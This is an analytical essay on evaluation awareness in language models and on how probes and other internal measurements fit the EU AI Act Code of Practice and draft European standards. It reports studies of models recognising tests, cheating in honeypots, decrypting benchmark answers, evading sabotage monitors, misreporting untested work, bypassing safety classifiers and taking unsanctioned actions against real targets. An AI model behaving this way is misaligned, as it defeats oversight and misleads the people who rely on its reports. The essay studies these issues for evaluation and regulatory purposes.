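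Counting how often models write that they are being tested misses any cases where they recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition in the activations of six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction. At its best layer, this direction separated real users' prompts from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, although at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign that it was aware of being tested.

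The internal scores also barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. Models may often recognise tests without saying so, or the probe may have partly detected style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. The experiment doesn't settle which, but it shows that a lack of written suspicion is poor evidence that a model took a test for real use.

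### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves. Researchers can check this by finding the direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, subtracting it by steering, and running the same test again. If the model now misbehaves more often, some of its earlier good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in an April 2026 system card. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the company searched the model's activations for representations of unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppressed them to see whether behaviour changed. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports internal signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural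 tests, including cases where the model wrote nothing about it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the work showed that Mythos adjusted its behaviour without leaving a trace in its reasoning.

Suppression experiments need a comparison with other directions, because strong steering can damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some strengths. In their steering tests, pushing activations towards the "evaluation" side raised the score for written awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. This is evidence that the direction affects what models write about tests, but the researchers did not measure whether steering made the models behave more safely.

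A cruder experiment needs no access to activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a "honeypot", a situation designed to tempt a model into cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line only reduced the previous model, Fable 5.1, from 57 to 53 percent. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously, but peralice calls the work very tentative, the comparison uses a single environment, and the extra line may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome.

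Anthropic's own figures for the same model family are broadly consistent with this. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined the transcripts from the behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

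cheema's complaint is that Anthropic published little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect. The direction matters a great deal, because a model that takes a situation for a test can also behave worse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. A rate of misbehaviour from a test could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what a model does in real use.

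Tests of ability have the same weakness. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

Outside evaluators have already had to limit their conclusions. Heidari and colleagues cite one that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals and rated its agreement "Uncertain". As *where we are on evaluation awareness* explains, METR's main concern was that evaluators learn less from honeypots when a model can recognise them as artificial.

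### Written reasoning as a third kind of evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer or act. This text is a model output, so it is strictly behavioural evidence, but testers use it much as they use internal measurements, to find out why a model did something. It is also much easier to read than activations. For instance, when Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model's chain of thought included the names of Apollo and METR and a description of the scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots".

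Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 estimates how much this reasoning helps a monitor. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, researchers told the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model monitoring it. It succeeded in about 25 percent of attempts when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and in 16 to 17 percent, roughly a third fewer, when the monitor could.

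The reasoning is good evidence only while it reflects what the model does, and training could weaken that link. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and its reasoning would mention fewer shortcuts either way. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone might wrongly conclude that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

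A model may also be able to control its reasoning on request. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to follow simple instructions in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain keyword, while it answered hard questions. It did this better than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The model also doesn't always need to reason in writing. In a second sabotage benchmark, LinuxArena, it evaded the monitor in about 22 percent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13 percent with it on.

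A model's reasoning can mislead even when it looks honest. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

In an interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argues that monitoring models' written reasoning will remain useful for longer than most people think. Google DeepMind (2025) includes this monitoring in a research partnership with AISI.

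The reason to measure activations is that developers don't normally score them during training, so the model has been under less pressure to produce activations that score well. That advantage could disappear if a developer trained a model to score well on a probe, because the model might learn to change the score without changing its behaviour. A provider that offered a probe's score as evidence would therefore need to state whether it had used the probe in training.

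### What developers publish, and how much it counts

Anthropic now regularly includes internal measurements in its system cards. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The card also reports measurements of the model's awareness of grading during training. According to Digital Applied (2026), about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments that were easy to game contained hidden awareness of a grader, and in 6 percent the model actively exploited it. This affected how the model presented its work, for example through extra hedging, but not the code itself.

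The card for Mythos 5.1 describes a different approach, in which Anthropic gave an AI investigator a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates the activations at a given token into a sentence. The investigator looked for places where these sentences differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, the model reported that a new strategy for a game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. At those tokens, the tool's descriptions included "never actually ran it in the session". In a simulated emotional support conversation that lasted many months, the model behaved well, but the descriptions referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned.

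Anthropic grouped the findings into ten patterns and concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. The findings are limited as evidence about the released model because all the activations came from an early version. They also don't show how common any of the patterns is, because the company applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The coding example is persuasive largely because a reader can confirm from the transcript that the model had no way to run code, but there is no similar check for the claim about the graded exercise.

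Google and OpenAI have also reported evaluation awareness in their own models, as Heidari and colleagues note. A developer can detect it without looking inside a model by counting how often the model's answers or reasoning mention being tested.

Internal measurements seem to have played a small part in decisions to release models. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5, it based its statement about alignment on an automated assessment of behaviour. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card likewise relies on the behavioural audit, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and tests of its ability to evade monitors. The internal measurements appear later, in a section on how far readers can trust the alignment assessment, so Anthropic uses them mainly to look for faults in its behavioural tests.

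Behaviour did change Anthropic's risk rating. In the same card, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR's (2026) outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 used similar evidence. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR also ran a few tests of its own through an ordinary connection that showed the model's reasoning. It was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, so it had less need to look at activations.

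The exact weight of any one result is hard to determine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a loose overall judgement about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good. But if a company doesn't state in advance which internal score would delay a release, an outsider can't tell whether a bad score would have affected the decision.

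### Could better behavioural tests be enough?

Because internal evidence is awkward, developers could improve their behavioural tests instead. They could make scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic resolved to do after Sonnet 4.5. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since the AISI incident showed that a model can be wrong about what is simulated. But the recommendation doesn't help with good results, because a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may not behave well elsewhere.

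Monitoring real work avoids the problem more directly, because there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases, together with some in which it launched helper agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. Shah, too, thinks the field overemphasises tests before release, although he makes an exception for everyday harms such as help with suicide notes. Monitoring still finds a problem only after the model has acted, and a monitor that reads outputs and reasoning can miss problems that show up in neither.

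Real use also provides far more cases than a test can. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n separate tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, 4,000 tests have about a 67 percent chance of missing the failure. A million real conversations would then produce around 100 cases. To check whether a model could deliberately use rarity to avoid detection, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a certain action 1 percent of the time. Unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a method for creating one, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts. Unintended rare failures are the more immediate worry. An internal measurement would help find them only if the trait behind them showed up in the activations even when the model behaved well.

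Testers could also copy peralice's experiment and run each scenario with and without a line that announces the test. A large difference would show that the model's behaviour depends on what situation it thinks it is in. A small difference would be harder to interpret. If a model cheated in 1 percent of runs either way, it might be honest in general, or it might have recognised both versions as tests. More realistic scenarios would reduce that doubt, but developers would have to keep improving the scenarios as models get better at spotting tests. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested could help distinguish the two explanations, if researchers had found the right representation.

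## Does the Code of Practice accept internal measurements?

Article 55 does not list acceptable methods of evaluation, so most providers will look for them in the Code of Practice. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative means of compliance used by companies that have not signed it, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from the AI policy research group GovAI.

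*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, does not rule out internal measurements, though it never uses the word "interpretability" and mentions activations only once. A signatory may use a probe, and has good reason to in one part of the assessment, but most of the chapter is better suited to evidence about behaviour.

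The chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Appendices give the details, and a glossary defines the main terms.

### What an evaluation has to cover

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". A capability is something the model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Affordances are features of the model's setup, such as access to tools, that affect what it can do.

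The "and/or" leaves some doubt about whether every signatory has to evaluate propensities, but leaving them out would be hard to justify for loss of control. Appendix 1.4 names loss of control as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its possible causes. Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten propensities as potential sources of systemic risk, including tendencies to use capabilities in harmful ways (for example, to manipulate or deceive) and to hallucinate, "lawlessness", and collusion with other AI models. Researchers have built persona vectors for several of these traits, including hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Sycophancy is not listed, but the list is not exhaustive.

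A separate list of capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1 includes the ability to recognise a test, so evaluation awareness counts as a possible source of risk as well as a problem for testers.

Measure 3.2 gives examples of evaluation methods, such as question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. These methods all observe what a model does or what people do with it. The example closest to interpretability is "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it, and which are useful for checking whether a probe can find that flaw. Since these are only examples, a signatory may use other methods. The glossary also defines "model evaluation" broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a probe would qualify.

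The clearest support for internal measurement is in Appendix 3.4. Signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Gradients show how small changes to the numbers inside a network would affect its output. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every next token before it picks one. Grading answers doesn't require activations, so the drafters evidently expected some evaluators to look inside the model. But the appendix does not require anyone to use this access, and "as appropriate" leaves room to argue that a given test doesn't call for it. Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent external evaluators.

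Appendix 3.4 also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the time has to suit the novelty of the method, so a team building a new probe could ask for longer. The appendix's technical qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, which an interpretability researcher would probably have. The team as a whole must also know the risk it is testing for, and researchers who can find directions in activations may not know much about how a model might escape human control.

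The strongest case for internal measurement is under Appendix 3.2, which covers *elicitation*, or getting a model to show everything it can do and tends to do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The appendix suggests giving the model more computing time or better tools, fine-tuning it and improving the prompts. None of these involves reading activations, but suppressing a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, would serve the same purpose. An internal measurement used this way only has to show whether testers can trust a behavioural result, not prove that the model is honest.

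### The three tests of rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines each and gives examples of how to demonstrate it.

*Internal validity* means that the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. A signatory could demonstrate it with large samples, significance tests, controls for confounding variables, or a strict separation between training data and test data. Careful researchers already take similar precautions when they build probes. A team that tried 40 versions of a score and reported only the best one would not meet this standard.

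The glossary also mentions "transparency-increasing techniques" as a way to demonstrate internal validity, so these too serve to show that some other evaluation is sound. Its example is reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings". Samwald and colleagues seem to have had written reasoning in mind, but Anthropic's natural language autoencoder would arguably also fit if the sentences it produces are accurate.

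*External validity* is harder to establish for a probe. Results must be "suitably calibrated" so that they can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The signatory therefore has to show that the probe's score tracks behaviour, as well as that the test resembles real use. A deceptiveness score of 1.8, for example, would have to correspond to something like the rate at which the model deceives ordinary users. But the definition doesn't require the proxy to be behaviour, so a probe that predicted conduct in real use better than test answers did would have the stronger claim to external validity.

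*Reproducibility* means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. This is easy for a probe in one sense, because the same activations and direction always give the same score. The glossary suggests publicly available APIs, which let other people's software use a model online, as one way to show reproducibility, but an API that returns only text can't be used to rerun a probe. The signatory would have to rely on the other suggestions, such as giving the AI Office the data, code and methods, or having a third party reproduce the result.

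These three tests apply to the full risk assessment, which signatories must complete before they put a model on the market. During development, Measure 1.2 requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations at points the signatory chooses, for example after a certain amount of training, and these need not meet Appendix 3. If the results are worrying, the signatory widens or deepens the assessment. These lighter evaluations are probably the easiest place in the Code to use a probe, because a probe takes little compute to run on every intermediate version of a model and only has to be good enough to justify a closer look.

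### Are probes best practice or state of the art?

The Code ranks "state of the art" above "best practice", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". The glossary's definition of "appropriate" adds a third level for "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art.

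Probes for traits such as deceptiveness don't yet seem to be best practice, because the definition of best practice depends on what providers accept. Even Anthropic, which regularly publishes internal measurements, seems to base its release decisions mainly on how its models behave.

Some of these methods have a better case for being called state of the art, since persona vectors and similar techniques are at the forefront of interpretability research. But Measure 3.2 is about evaluating systemic risk, and an advanced interpretability technique can give a regulator less information about deception than a good set of realistic scenarios would. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is plausibly a state-of-the-art way to minimise deception during tests, but a deceptiveness score on its own probably isn't state of the art.

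The classification matters because "at least state-of-the-art" is a minimum. If suppression experiments are the state of the art under Appendix 3.2, a signatory that never looks at activations might not meet it. The AI Office would probably not reach that conclusion from one developer's practice, and the appendix leaves the choice of technique open. The argument would be stronger if other providers adopted the method.

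A signatory could also present a probe as an innovation. Under recital (f), if providers can "demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient, others should recognise this as advancing the state of the art. To demonstrate that a probe does as well as a behavioural test, a provider would have to run both and compare them, so the probe would save no work the first time. It might save work on later models if the provider could show that the comparison still held.

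Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep a record of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method. The AI Office can ask for these reasons. It can also ask for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after releasing the model. Conventional tests need the same justification as unusual ones, so a probe is at no formal disadvantage. In practice, the justification for a probe will be longer, because the signatory can't point to general acceptance of the method.

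### Where behaviour and capabilities come first

The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviours that help a model evade oversight. Under this definition, a model that never misled anyone would not be deceptive, even if it had a high deceptiveness score. The score could still be evidence that the model will deceive someone later. It could also be relevant to the glossary's example of a model that detects an evaluation and then underperforms, because this detection happens inside the model and may not show in its answers.

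Under Measure 4.1, propensities are secondary to capabilities when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, signatories must define *risk tiers*, levels of risk that trigger particular safeguards. The tiers must be measurable and defined "in terms of model capabilities", but signatories may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. They can use a different kind of criterion for some risks where tiers don't work, but not for the four in Appendix 1.4. Loss of control is one of the four, so a signatory could not define its tier for that risk only as a deceptiveness score above 2.5.

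Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must explain how testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs, so that others can interpret the results independently. Five transcripts from a behavioural test would show a reader at the AI Office roughly what the testers counted as a lie. But if a probe gives high scores to honest-looking transcripts, the reader can hardly judge from five of them whether the scores are right. Attaching the activations would not help, since people can't read them.

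Measure 7.3 also requires "all results" of evaluations that help in understanding the systemic risks. If a provider's probe gave an alarming score relevant to a systemic risk, the provider would have to report it along with any reassuring behavioural tests. This protects the AI Office from selective reporting, but it might also make a cautious company reluctant to build the probe. The drafters removed an earlier rule that would have required Model Reports to match the documents behind a company's internal decisions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one similar concern about that rule, which was that legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

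### One claim about deception, step by step

Suppose a signatory wants to write in its Model Report that "this model's tendency to deceive is acceptably low for loss-of-control risk". Its testers have run 2,000 scenarios in which lying would help the model reach its goal, and graders found lies in four. A probe flagged 60 transcripts, including those four. (The numbers are invented.) The probe can't replace other evidence at any stage of the assessment, but it can add much more at some stages than at others.

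The first stage is to identify the risks. Every signatory must assess loss of control, so a low probe score can't remove it from the list. Under Measure 2.2, the signatory must then develop scenarios for how this might happen. For example, a model working as a coding agent inside the company might hide a change that switches off monitoring. The flagged transcripts could suggest a scenario nobody had thought of, so at this stage the probe only prompts further work.

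For the evaluations under Measure 3.2, the main evidence is the count of four lies in 2,000 scenarios, or 0.2 percent, because the Code defines deception as behaviour. The other 56 transcripts that the probe flagged are worth reading closely. If staff find that ten of them contain misleading statements that the graders missed, the count rises to 14, or 0.7 percent. That is still a behavioural finding, although the probe led staff to it. If they find nothing, the flags may be false alarms, or the model may have been disposed to deceive without doing so. The 1,940 transcripts that the probe did not flag give the claim some support, but how much depends on how reliably the probe has caught known lies.

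The signatory could then repeat the scenarios while suppressing the model's representation of being tested, to help meet Appendix 3.2. If the number of lies stays close to four, the original count becomes more believable. If it rises to 100, the signatory can't rely on the original count unless it can show that the steering itself damaged the model. Internal measurement helps most at this stage, and a test that only reads outputs can't fully replace it.

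Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate", or it can be a range of probabilities and costs. A probe score is not such an estimate, even when it is expressed as a probability. If a logistic probe gives an answer a probability of 0.02, that is the chance that the answer belongs with the deceptive examples, given the mix of examples in the probe's training data, and not the chance that the model will escape human control. The score could be one of several inputs supporting a judgement that deception is unlikely.

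How much a probe score matters then depends on how the signatory has defined its tiers under Measure 4.1. Suppose a tier covers models that can hide sabotage from a monitor. Testers can measure this ability by telling the model to try, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, so the result depends less on what the model is inclined to do. A model that falls well short of the tier may be acceptable whatever its probe score. If the model has the capability, its tendency to deceive matters much more. The wording of Measure 4.1 seems to allow a tier that combines capability and tendency, such as "can hide sabotage, and deceives in more than 1 percent of scenarios".

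With four lies in 2,000 scenarios, the model is below that 1 percent limit. But if all 60 flagged transcripts reflected deception, the rate would be 3 percent, three times the limit. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment, and the other 56 flags, which nobody can explain, are a source of uncertainty. The signatory would need a good reason to count them all as false alarms. Internal scores can therefore do more to weaken the claim than to establish it.

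The signatory might also run the probe on live conversations and block answers that score too high. The probe would then be a safety mitigation, and the signatory would have to show that it catches deception, which is different from showing that the model rarely deceives. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluations must test whether a mitigation works as planned and whether people can get round it, to the extent that the decision about acceptable risk depends on the mitigation. They must also consider how likely the mitigation is to become less effective. Testers would try to make the model deceive without raising the probe's score.

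Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify its conclusion in the Model Report and to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the justification relies on a probe, one such condition is further training, particularly if the developer trains the model to score well on that probe. The signatory should also explain why it discounted the 56 flags.

After release, a probe is again used mainly to prompt other work. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer stands. A sharp rise in the deceptiveness score after a model update could indicate that the model's propensities have changed. New research could also trigger a report update if it substantially improved evaluation methods or undermined the external validity of the old tests.

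A probe result could also affect which duties apply to the signatory's next model. Under Appendix 2.2, some duties are lighter for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known difference, such as in its propensities, that could materially increase the risk. A bad probe score could count as such a difference and rule out the lighter duties, though a good score can't replace the benchmarks.

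### How the drafts changed

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code of Practice on 14 November 2024 (press release, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). By the second draft, the list of propensities included a "tendency to 'deceive'", hallucination, power-seeking and collusion.

Two changes between the second draft and the final text affect internal measurements, one unfavourably and one favourably. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let signatories define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a combination. The final text puts capabilities first, which makes it harder to build a tier around a trait. The second draft also called for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, but the final text requires only that tiers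 be measurable. This removes an obstacle for internal measurements, because scores from different models have no common scale.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on third draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code* gives benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations as examples of the draft's evaluation techniques. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also contained an early form of recital (f), as a drafting principle. The drafters wanted to support wider adoption of less burdensome approaches that providers could show were at least as safe.

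The case against requiring interpretability was fairly strong in early 2025. The Code was supposed to focus on outcomes, and it emphasized evaluations largely because the Act requires them. No interpretability technique was reliable enough to make compulsory for managing systemic risk. Naming one in a rule might also have tied providers to a method that researchers would soon abandon, and the 2026 dispute over neurons suggests this danger was real.

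In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published that spring, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was too early to require companies to examine their models' internals, since nobody knew what such a law should require. He favoured making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from each other. The final Code partly does this, since signatories' internal measurements belong in the Model Report if they are relevant to a systemic risk. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and under Measure 10.2 the public gets at most a summary, so competitors will learn little from it.

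*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended replacing the emphasis on "white- or grey-box access" (full or partial access to a model's inner workings) with flexibility for work with external experts. It also argued that the science of AI evaluation was still young and that few external experts could assess systemic risks at the model level. The final text still names activations, gradients and logits, but only "as appropriate".

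### Guidance since the Code's publication

A signatory that follows every measure may still fail to satisfy the AI Office, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the chapter's statement of objectives. The Office could accept that a signatory chose and documented its probe in line with the Code and still conclude that the signatory had not adequately assessed the risk of deception.

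In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. They also wanted the AI Office to continually advise providers on how to comply in light of new developments. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. The European Commission still offers the July 2025 version on its page about the Code, with no mention of a revision.

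The guidance published in 2026 seems not to cover internal measurements. Signatories discuss the Code's application in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office gave advice about behaviour, explaining how data on real-world use can complement pre-release evaluations, as CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports. In October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. A similar analysis of Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a probe.

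Without such guidance, providers make many of the important choices themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that a safety claim involves decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It argues that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. That argument is slightly too strong for signatories, since Measure 10.1 requires them to record key decisions and justify their choice of methods. But they only have to provide those records when the AI Office asks, and the public may never see them.

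GovAI finds a related problem in evaluations of biological risk, where results are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Internal measurements would be even harder to compare because they leave more choices to the provider. If two signatories each reported a deceptiveness score, the AI Office could use Measure 10.1 to ask how they made those choices, but knowing this would not put the scores on the same scale.

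## What do European standards say about internal measurements?

A European standard could make providers' deceptiveness scores comparable by setting a single method for measuring them. A provider that followed the standard would also gain the presumption of conformity, which the Code doesn't offer. No one seems to be preparing such a standard. The European standards now nearing completion cover high-risk AI systems and contain little about what happens inside a model.

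### How a harmonised standard comes about

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It sent the request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. According to the Commission, the committee dates from June 2021, and experts apply to join it through their national standards body. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards.

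A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and send comments, and then normally to a second, formal vote. The Commission reviews the draft before the enquiry and assesses the standard again after publication. If the Commission concludes that the standard accurately reflects the Act, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after this citation. An annex to each standard shows which clauses cover which parts of the Act.

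Approving a standard can take a long time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few countries voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. A revised version went to a formal vote that closed in June.

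To save time, CEN and CENELEC are temporarily letting some drafts skip the formal vote once they pass their enquiry, with JTC 21 dealing with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exception covers six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of late 2026. This may be tolerable for a standard on record-keeping, but it would be riskier for a disputed method of measurement, because providers could be relying on the method before the committee had answered its critics.

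### No standard yet for general-purpose models

Article 40 allows for standards on general-purpose AI models. Its first paragraph makes the presumption of conformity available for these models as well as for high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). Its second paragraph requires the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems, but for the duties of model providers only "as applicable" (copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission must in any case request a document on energy-efficient development of these models.

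The Commission is apparently delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code of Practice first, according to a report by the news service MLex on the EU's "wait-and-see approach". The ten areas in its existing request for standards, from risk management to conformity assessment, all concern AI systems or their providers. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, reports 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development as of July 2026. None of the major ones it lists is about general-purpose models.

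The phrase "standardised protocols" in Article 55 has no official meaning. It can hardly refer only to harmonised standards, since none existed when the duty began and every provider would have been in breach from that day. It could mean protocols that many developers share, such as public benchmarks, in which case a provider's own probe would not qualify, however carefully it was built. Or it could mean any procedure that a provider writes down in advance and applies in the same way each time. A probe could then qualify if the provider fixed the layer, the rule for handling tokens and the threshold before looking at the results.

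The second reading seems slightly too generous, because a method that only one company uses is not "standardised" in the ordinary sense. A cautious provider would therefore use a probe only alongside shared behavioural benchmarks.

A provider could also use parts of the standards for high-risk systems. This would not give it a presumption of conformity with Article 55, but it could show that it had followed an established procedure. How much this would help a provider using a probe as evidence depends on what the draft standards contain.

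### What the drafts for high-risk systems ask for

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules behind these drafts to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the European Commission, the original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so JTC 21 has gained at least a year.

The European Commission describes the standards it has requested as "technology-neutral and performance-based". Such standards specify the result a provider must achieve but not the technique, so they are unlikely to require or rule out reading a model's activations.

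EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. It also calls the standard harmonised, but that requires a citation in the Official Journal as well as adoption by CEN and CENELEC. After the June vote, an entry in CEN's standards catalogue, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marked EN 18286 "Not Harmonized". Estonia's standards body, EVS, links the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard concerns how a company organises and documents its work. A provider could include its procedure for building probes in its quality management system. This would help show who chose a probe's threshold and when, but not whether the threshold was a good one.

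The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), went to enquiry in a version dated May 2026. It is more useful here because it defines evidence broadly. "Objective evidence" is "data supporting the existence or verity of something", and it can come from observation, measurement, testing or other means. A probe score is a measurement, so it could count if it supported the claim. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels, so a provider that used a deceptiveness score would have to choose and defend its own limit.

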